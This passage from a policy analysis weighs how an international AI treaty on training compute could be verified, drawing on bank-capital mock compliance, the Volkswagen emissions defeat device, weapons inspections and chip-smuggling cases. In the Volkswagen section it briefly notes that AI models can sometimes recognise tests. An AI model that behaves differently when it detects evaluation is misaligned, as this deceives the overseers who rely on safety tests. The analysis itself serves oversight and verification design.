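After the financial crisis of 1997–98, most East Asian governments promised to adopt international standards for banking and accounting. In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, Walter (2004) predicts that a government will adopt a standard formally but not in substance when complying is expensive for private firms and hard for outsiders to check. The government can then satisfy foreign investors and the IMF without hurting its own banks. Walter calls this "mock" compliance in *Governing finance* (2008).

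He first compares how ten major East Asian economies responded to two standards. One asked governments to publish economic data. This cost firms little, and the IMF's website showed whether each country met the requirements, which eight of the ten did. International accounting standards were costly to firms and hard for outsiders to assess, and none of the ten had fully adopted them. This shows that cost and visibility matter, but it doesn't show what leads countries to comply only on paper, because a country that hasn't adopted a standard isn't pretending to comply with it.

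Bank capital provides better evidence of compliance only on paper. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and the international minimum was 8 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. In early 2002, Indonesian banks reported an average of 19.3 percent and Thai banks 13.1 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for American banks. But the credit-rating agency Moody's gave American banks an average grade of B for financial strength, Thai banks D− and Indonesian banks E, the lowest grade. These grades cover more than capital, so the gap between them and the reported figures doesn't measure false reporting directly.

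Thai Danu Bank belonged to a Singapore group, and Singapore's regulator made the parent disclose how Thai Danu's accounts would look under Singapore's rules for classifying loans. Its bad loans would have been about five times higher, and the bank, though solvent under Thai accounting, would have been technically insolvent. Thai rules let banks reclassify a troubled loan as healthy soon after renegotiating it, even though many such loans later went bad again. In Japan, deferred tax assets made up more than half of the core capital at major banks. These were mostly past losses that a bank could set against tax if it made profits in future.

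Walter distinguishes between a government that chooses not to enforce a rule, an agency that lacks the capacity to enforce it, and firms that evade it. Outsiders often can't tell these apart, and a government in breach has a strong incentive to say the failure was beyond its control. The managerial and enforcement schools would therefore disagree about why many of the same banks fail to comply.

The IMF and World Bank also had a stake in what they reported. If they had announced that a country's banks were short of capital, they might have started a bank run and damaged their relations with its government. An international AI inspectorate could face the same problem if it depended on the United States and China for access and money. A finding against either country might also end the treaty.

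Singapore and Hong Kong complied much more fully and set their own minimum at 12 percent. Walter argues that they did so because their banks had suffered less in the crisis and could afford it. In later slides on bank capital, he reported less cheating than he would have expected. High cost and low visibility therefore probably make mock compliance more likely but not inevitable.

More recent work suggests that pressure to adopt standards can produce paper compliance. Jones (2020), in *The Puzzle*, follows eleven developing countries and regions. In 2015 only three had implemented any part of the newer, more complex banking standards, but by January 2019 all except Ethiopia had. Governments and banks wanted to impress foreign investors and regulators, which requires only that the rules look right from abroad. Reducing financial risk was rarely the main reason. Jones cautions that adoption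 is much easier to measure than compliance. Complex standards presumably make compliance even harder to measure. A clerk could work out a bank's required capital under the original standard on the back of an envelope, while its successor can require over 200 million calculations for a large bank.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory. Software in the cars detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported. It then turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving the controls worked less well, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

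The discovery was partly an accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected American models to prove it. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who tested a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road and in the laboratory. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), the tests ran from March to May 2013, and the team submitted its final report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers admitted the deception to Californian regulators only in September 2015. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB, credits the researchers with raising the first questions. The EPA's checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had found nothing.

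The affected models went back to 2009, so the violation lasted about six years. It continued for almost sixteen months after the researchers had reported their results. In the illustrative model of AI restraint, seven months without detection were enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and accepted a further $4.3 billion in penalties. American law already allowed heavy penalties when Volkswagen installed the software, but that did not deter the company, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught.

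The Volkswagen case also limits what one can conclude from the tankers. Segregated tanks keep oil and ballast water apart whether or not anyone is watching. Volkswagen's cars had emissions controls too, and would have passed an inspection that only checked that the parts were present. Equipment that software can turn down needs checking in use, at times and under conditions the operator can't predict. AI models can sometimes recognise tests as well, which creates a similar problem for safety standards.

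### Which rule would a training cap resemble?

A ban on training above a certain amount of computation has most of the weaknesses of a discharge limit. A rule that restricts large chip clusters to monitored data centres is more like an equipment rule, but only partly.

| | Discharge limit | Tanker equipment | Training cap | Monitored data centres only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to break it | 300 in a tanker's life | one | about 3,000 a year, for a site with 100,000 H100s and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | each time someone installs a large cluster |
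| Who would know in advance | the crew | builder, insurer, classification society | the developer's staff | chip suppliers, builders, power companies |
| Who could act | mainly the flag state | any port state | the developer's own government | its own government, and foreign suppliers |

The number of chances follows from the draft treaty's figures, by which a run at a site that size would pass the cap in under three hours. Most of those runs would be pointless, but an inspector who visited every few months could miss the one that mattered. A monitored-facilities rule is easier to check, because compliance depends on whether a building full of AI chips is on the register. Few companies make advanced chips, so an owner would struggle to equip an unlisted site in secret.

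But those witnesses help only if they are free to refuse or report. Shipbuilders and insurers wanted to protect their own businesses, and a shipowner couldn't easily order them to stay quiet. A government running a secret project could order domestic chipmakers and power companies to stay quiet. The rule would therefore work better against a company that defies its government than against a government that breaks the treaty itself.

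A monitored data centre also leaves its owner with all the chips needed for a forbidden run, whereas segregated tanks prevent oily ballast. The rule moves the chips to where someone can watch them, and its value depends on monitoring devices that can detect what the chips are computing and that the owner can't fool. Hardware that physically couldn't join a large cluster would be more like the tanks.

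The larger difference is that tankers had to enter foreign ports and data centres do not. Port visits let states that cared about pollution act against ships registered in states that did not. The draft treaty lets the United States and China veto challenge inspections, which puts each country in much the same position as a flag state judging its own ships. Other states could refuse to sell chips to a violator or to buy its AI services. This might deter a company that depends on exports, but it would matter much less to a military project with no foreign customers.

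Safety standards face a further problem because both of Walter's conditions could apply to them. Meeting a serious standard could delay a very profitable product, and outsiders would struggle to judge whether the developer had met it. A government that wanted its companies to stay ahead could adopt the standard, appoint a regulator and accept weak evidence of compliance. Thai Danu suggests a partial remedy, in which an evaluator from another country assesses the same model under its own rules and both results are published.

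### The case against equipment rules

The shipping states reasonably objected that discharge limits could protect the sea just as well as the equipment rule, for less money. Mitchell agrees that full compliance with those limits would have essentially ended oil pollution from tankers. Governments paid more for a rule that owners would follow. The extra expense was probably worth it for oil, but AI developers would be right to ask how much extra safety they would get for the money.

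A rule that requires specific equipment can also keep an industry using an older technology. The U.S. Code's *Tank vessel construction standards* require tankers carrying oil in American waters to have double hulls, with some exceptions. An engineer who invented a different hull that spilled less oil would still generally have to build a double one, though this doesn't show that the rule has in fact held back better designs. An AI treaty that required one particular monitoring device might similarly discourage chips that were safer or easier to verify but incompatible with it.

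Finally, people can install everything a rule requires and still leave much of the harm untouched. Intentional discharges were only about a quarter of the oil entering the ocean, so even perfect tanker equipment could not have dealt with the rest. For AI, this problem would grow over time, because more efficient training would let developers do more and more with clusters too small for the register. Segregated tanks, by comparison, work as well after twenty years as when they were new.

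Drafters could let a technical body lower the thresholds and approve new devices without renegotiating the treaty. The parties would then argue about each revision, and a government whose companies were close to a limit would have an incentive to delay it. MARPOL's drafters kept the discharge limits alongside the equipment rule, and an AI treaty could likewise keep the training cap for runs outside monitored facilities. If an intelligence service found such a run, the developer could not defend itself by showing that its registered data centres complied with the rules.

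## What have weapons inspectors detected, and what have they missed?

A register of data centres is useful only if it is complete, but inspectors can check what is on a list much more easily than they can find what is missing from it. Weapons treaties provide about sixty years of evidence on both tasks.

### Iraq's declared and undeclared programmes

Before 1991, nuclear inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked much like an audit. A state without nuclear weapons told the IAEA what nuclear material it held, and inspectors measured the material, sealed or filmed it, and compared the totals with the state's accounts. In Iraq, the material they checked included the highly enriched uranium fuel of two research reactors.

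Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. It did some of this work at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors visited. According to an IAEA account, the press had speculated for years, but the agency had no hard information, and national governments held the little that existed.

The IAEA uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm. Its declaration that April still listed only nuclear material it had already declared. Iraq had buried most of the equipment for one enrichment method, which separates uranium isotopes with large magnets, and later dug it up and drove it from site to site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors traced the equipment to military camps but could not get in. While guards stopped them at the front gate,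 the inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by a back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The inspectors had intelligence from other governments and were working in a defeated country, advantages that an ordinary treaty does not provide.

Asculai (2002), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, attributes the reform that followed largely to the discoveries in Iraq. In May 1997 the agency adopted a model protocol to address undeclared activity. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect the tiny particles that enrichment leaves behind.

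With this access, the IAEA can judge whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. If it finds no sign of undeclared material or activity, it draws a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. This conclusion does not prove that a state has no secret programme. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran began applying it provisionally in 2016 and stopped in 2021.

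### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected.

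Inspections might not have found it either. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, uses work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why biology is so hard to inspect. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification system to the convention, partly because of disputes over those secrets, biodefence and export controls.

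Iraq hid its enrichment work for roughly a decade while inspectors were visiting the country, so inspections of declared sites would probably not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme quickly. Inspections did make it harder for Iraq to use its declared nuclear fuel undetected, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable safeguard.

### An inspection right that nobody has used

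The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much better record on declared weapons. By July 2023 its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total it puts at 72,304 tonnes. This was substantive compliance, because inspectors checked that the weapons themselves had been destroyed.

The convention relies on challenge inspections to find undeclared weapons. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. The rules favour the state that asks, because *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that blocking a request takes a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members. A single vote would be enough to block a request under the draft AI treaty.

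No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that the OPCW has only held practice inspections, most recently at a chemical plant in Bangkok in 2011. She adds that the inspected state can reject the area inspectors ask to search, so they may find nothing even if the weapons exist. A failed search would embarrass the accuser and help the violator. The accuser might also have to reveal how it learned about the site.

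Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal published by Uppsala University, that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it is probably not the whole explanation, since governments also have gentler options. By the end of 1999, almost a third of OPCW members' initial declarations were still missing. Trapp says the OPCW avoided calling such failures non-compliance and offered legal and technical help instead, much as the managerial school would advise. This approach worked fairly well, though slowly, for missing declarations but did much less about hidden weapons.

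In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection request would have tested the procedure on a case where suspicion was already public, but inspectors would still have needed a hostile government to let them in.

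### Syria's missing weapons

In 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened military action, and under that threat Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017, when Syria should have had no sarin left, another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, and in their final report they held the Syrian government responsible for the attack.

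In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding questions. Syria did neither, and in 2021 it became the first member to lose its voting rights, as AP (2026) reported.

Inspectors made real progress in Syria only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these. Syria's new government amended the declaration in June, adding a production plant and two storage sites. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, a UN official told the Security Council (UN transcript, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

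The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, even though the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had completed none of the steps demanded in 2020. Members had agreed in late 2025 that the council could take progress into account. The decision to restore them rewarded a cooperative government for unfinished work. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and inspectors found more suspected weapons equipment in early November, according to SANA, the Syrian state news agency. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

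The OPCW's inspectors had been right about the declaration, but it took them about twelve years and a change of government to find munitions that proved it. The weapons, found in May, make it hard to believe Russia's delegate, who told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had politicised the issue and dragged it out for more than ten years. An AI inspectorate could end up in the OPCW's position if it knew that a few thousand chips were missing from a country's register but not where they were.

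### Eighteen inspections a year

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which could be checked without finding hidden factories. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes. Each could also watch the other's bases by satellite and make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, as SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* explains.

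Up to ten of those inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors chose a missile there and counted its warheads. A few random checks like this can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose one side had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Ten random checks would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

and another ten the next year would raise the probability to 0.88. If it had cheated on only one missile out of 700, ten checks would find that missile about 1.4 percent of the time. This hardly mattered, because one overloaded missile would not change the nuclear balance. Random visits would protect a training cap less well, because a single forbidden run could matter.

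By most accounts, the system worked while both sides cooperated. American officials say both countries met the limits by 2018. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the main limits but stopped sharing data and notifications, and the United States then did the same, as FAS's *The Aftermath* describes.

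New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that there were no active negotiations to replace it and, for the first time in decades, no binding limits on the US and Russian nuclear arsenals.

Russia ended its cooperation because of a war, even though inspections had not exposed any large violation. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could end cooperation on a US-China AI agreement in the same way. American knowledge of Russian forces declined only gradually after 2023, because satellites could still count silos and arsenals change slowly. By contrast, an AI inspectorate that lost access to a large data centre might know very little within days about how the centre was being used.

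### Three inspections or seven?

Nobody can calculate from the technology alone how much verification is enough. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States demanded seven.

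As Daley points out, no scientist had derived either number from what seismographs could detect. Each government was deciding how much doubt about the other it could tolerate, and the Soviet Union was also deciding how much foreign access it would risk. They disagreed about inspection procedures too. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

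Technical evidence still limits what a reasonable person can claim. A state can muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that favored this method, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. Both arguments had scientific support. Daley, following the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, concludes that political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, and that some exploit the uncertainty to defeat a treaty they dislike.

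A training cap would raise the same argument. The parties would have to agree how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. In the earlier model of detection lags, the answer depends on the gains from cheating, which the two governments may estimate very differently. A senator who opposed the treaty could also always describe another way to evade it.

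### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Inspections also reveal secrets. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that the information a state needs to check an agreement can also give that state a military advantage. New technology can therefore make monitoring more effective without making a treaty easier to reach.

Negotiators have sometimes limited what inspectors learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They checked vehicles leaving the gate for banned SS-20 missiles, but did not have to watch the production line. The Soviet Union also made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with the same first stage, so inspectors needed physical measurements to tell the two apart. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

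Daley thinks AI would make this trade-off harder. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. To check these declarations, monitors might want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips are used. But those data could also reveal which sites do military work, how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and how a company organises its training.

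A government that feared this would restrict the data. The other side would be less sure of compliance, and its domestic critics would demand stricter verification, which would need more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could find more evidence of cheating in the same records, but it could also extract more secrets, including from data an inspectorate had stored years before.

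Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. He also wants the two sides to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

His argument explains why a government might reject a more powerful monitoring device, but it does not show that the cycle is inevitable. A device that could reliably report only that a run had stayed below the cap would provide assurance while revealing very little. Researchers have reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that this is far from protecting a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. The problem also depends on the rule, because counting chips reveals less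 than continuously recording what they are doing, though it also proves less about compliance.

### Could an alarm replace an accuser?

The Uppsala proposal is meant to remove one of the political obstacles, the need for one government to accuse another before an inspection. A new international organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and any data that operators chose to provide. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an on-site inspection.

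Andersson Sundén and colleagues base the design on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. This difference reflects what negotiators chose and does not measure whether remote monitoring caught any violators. In 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in the database, the parties inspected each other, so a treaty between only the United States and China would have little precedent for an independent inspectorate.

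Automatic triggers would still improve on challenge inspections alone. States can agree on a formula before they know which of them it will embarrass, which is easier than accusing a powerful country later. The host could still refuse entry, as Iraq did, but a refusal would warn the other parties early.

False alarms would be a serious problem. If the organisation assessed 1,000 data centres every day, and each compliant one set off an alarm on one day in a thousand, inspectors would face about 365 false alarms a year. They could make the trigger less sensitive, but would then miss more real violations, and the parties would argue about where to set it, much as negotiators once argued about three inspections or seven. More continuous data would also increase the fear of spying that Daley describes. Power and export records reveal less than data from inside a facility, but they are less precise.

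Automatic triggers are probably most useful at declared sites, where inspectors know what normal activity looks like. States should keep the right to demand inspections elsewhere, because an intelligence service may know about a building that no sensor covers.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear comparison works best for the physical side of AI. Large training runs, like enrichment plants, need scarce equipment from a few suppliers, large buildings and a lot of power. In both cases, inspectors can combine declarations, continuous monitoring and visits, and their main worry is an undeclared site.

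An inspector who swabs a wall may find evidence of uranium enrichment from years earlier, but computation leaves no similar trace. A chip looks much the same after a forbidden training run as after answering chatbot questions, so inspectors would need records made at the time, which the owner could try to falsify. Seizure would also be less effective than it is for uranium, since taking one copy of a model does little if someone has made another.

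Dual use is also harder to handle with AI than with nuclear material. Nuclear material has peaceful uses too, but inspectors can measure its enrichment, which is usually below 5 percent in power-station fuel and around 90 percent in weapons. No similar measurement distinguishes a cluster training a medical model from one training a model for cyberattacks. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology to which limits based on counting do not apply. This is a good objection to counting "AI weapons", but a weaker one to capping large training runs, which inspectors could in principle count.

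Most nuclear weapons facilities belong to governments, whereas private companies own most frontier data centres. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can design rules. Chemical inspectors already visit private plants, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. But AI companies would compete with an inspectorate for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have to pay far more than the IAEA and OPCW do, or accept that many of its best people would leave to work for the companies they had inspected.

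## Could a state or company hide the chips it uses?

Inspectors would have to find a violator's chips during the forbidden run, or preferably before it began, because the chips show no trace of it afterwards. How hard this is depends on how many chips the run needs, and therefore on where the treaty sets its cap.

### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so this cap would have left developers some room to grow. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a more cautious figure than the draft treaty's for an H100, a run at the cap takes

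10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts. The draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts over the same period.

| | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
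|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 2.9 million chip-days | 29,000 chip-days |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 29,000 | 290 |
| Price of the chips, at the draft treaty's 2025 figure | about $900 million | about $9 million |
| Power | 40 megawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| American homes that use as much electricity | about 34,000 | about 340 |

The larger run needs a substantial data centre, while the smaller one needs about 36 standard AI servers, which would fit in a rented room. Many lawful businesses own a few hundred AI chips, so inspectors policing the lower cap would also have far more innocent sites to check. A lower cap may still be worth having because it forbids more of the dangerous work, but it would be much harder to enforce.

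Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator might also split a large run across several data centres with around 5,000 chips each. Six of them could complete the 10²⁶ run in about 100 days if the links between them didn't slow the work much, and each would draw only about 7 megawatts.

### Following chips from the factory

Chip manufacturers know how many advanced chips they have sold, but outsiders mostly have to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosed figure of 7 million chips from two recent generations by October 2025. The 29,000 chips for the larger run are 0.4 percent of that figure, and the 290 for the smaller run are 0.004 percent. Estimates from revenue can't be that precise, so an inspectorate would need the manufacturers' own records, with serial numbers. No international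 body receives those records today, and they would not cover a factory that a government kept secret.

Chips sold before a treaty are another gap, although their share of total computing power would shrink as new chips were sold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for two years after a treaty began, older chips would provide only about 16 percent of all the computing power ever sold, but they could still exceed a fixed cap many times over.

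A register of chip owners would show when a company had bought more chips than it could account for, but it might reveal little about who uses them. According to Chinese financing documents described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. There is no international register of AI chips, but Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

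Inspectors could also count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, because it needs access to the buildings but no new technology. Nvidia already inspects some customers, and one inspection shows how uncertain a count can be. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

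Even if the 50,000 chips missing from the first count were no faster than H100s, they could complete the 10²⁶ run in 58 days and the 10²⁴ run in about 14 hours.

Inspectors can also mistake substitute machines for the real ones. In a case involving the American server maker Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them, as Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports. Inspectors would therefore need to switch on and test at least a random sample of machines.

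### Searching for an undeclared site

Governments can do some of the searching without the suspect's permission. Commercial satellite images can show objects less than a metre across, so analysts might spot cooling units or equipment deliveries, and infrared images can reveal waste heat. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections. Wasil and colleagues point out that a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. A violator might not need to do either for the smaller run, because its 0.4 megawatts of heat would be hard to distinguish from that of ordinary buildings.

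Electricity data can expose a large site, give a rough idea of how much computing it does, and show that a company's story is implausible. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand had only a few hundred. But a government could put a secret data centre inside a power station, where foreign analysts would struggle to separate its electricity use from everything else.

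Customs records already provide some evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats this gap as a possible sign of smuggling, though the gap doesn't identify the chips or their buyers. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced individual routes through trade, company and Chinese government records and found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That is about 0.4% of the gap, so public records are apparently much better for detecting a problem than for finding the chips. They also don't reveal chips that a country makes for itself.

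Informants may be the best hope of finding a small site. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A similar scheme for AI chips could encourage builders and technicians to report a secret data centre where they had worked. But installing 290 chips might require only a few trusted people, and someone who exposed a secret government project to foreigners would risk prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff, so that talking to an inspector would not in itself attract suspicion.

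### Chips that prove where they are

A chip could also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so no chip there could answer in time.

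A quick answer can prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow one might only mean that the network is congested. An unplugged chip doesn't answer at all, so inspectors would have to decide how many missing answers to tolerate. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could steal a chip's key. The thief could install it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer correctly while the real chip worked elsewhere. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering for this method to be secure.

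Simpler location tools are already in use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, reports which chips a customer has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia had shipped 7 million chips by October 2025, so the tool covers less than 2 percent of that number.

### Rules that cost the seller money

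American export controls are the best available test of how chip rules work in practice. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the limits several times. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change could permit exports of up to a million chips. But Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

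Nvidia loses sales when it complies, and its customers can profit by cheating because banned chips sometimes resell in China for one and a half to two times their original price. Nvidia also has to look for violations by companies that pay it billions of dollars. In June 2025 its lawyers put Megaspeed, a major customer for about two years, on a no-sale list after some inspections of the company were blocked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that he learned of a government investigation of Megaspeed "sometime in 2024".

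The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Diversion and resale* combines two methods. The first starts with known allegations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false reports and undetected smuggling to reach a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, which gives 700,000.

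Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI put it at 10 to 80 percent, with a median guess of 25 percent influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch's table of alleged diversions. If Nvidia has found almost all of Megaspeed's chips, the estimate based on allegations should be lower.

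CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, made a broadly similar estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. But Epoch AI based part of its model on this work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using its own model of chip production and destinations, estimates a much higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. That might mean about 1.5 million of Nvidia's newer chips, according to Tom's Hardware, though the estimate may also cover part of 2026.

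The prosecutions give firmer but smaller numbers:

- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two other men. They say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.
- On 1 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million, which he allegedly sent through countries including Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.
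- Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers with false papers that named Japan as the destination. Of these, 74 reached China.

These are accusations, and the chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore firm in a fourth case, has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald sees a common pattern in which a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need and receives them anyway. A regulator could cheaply check for such orders.

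### Renting the chips abroad

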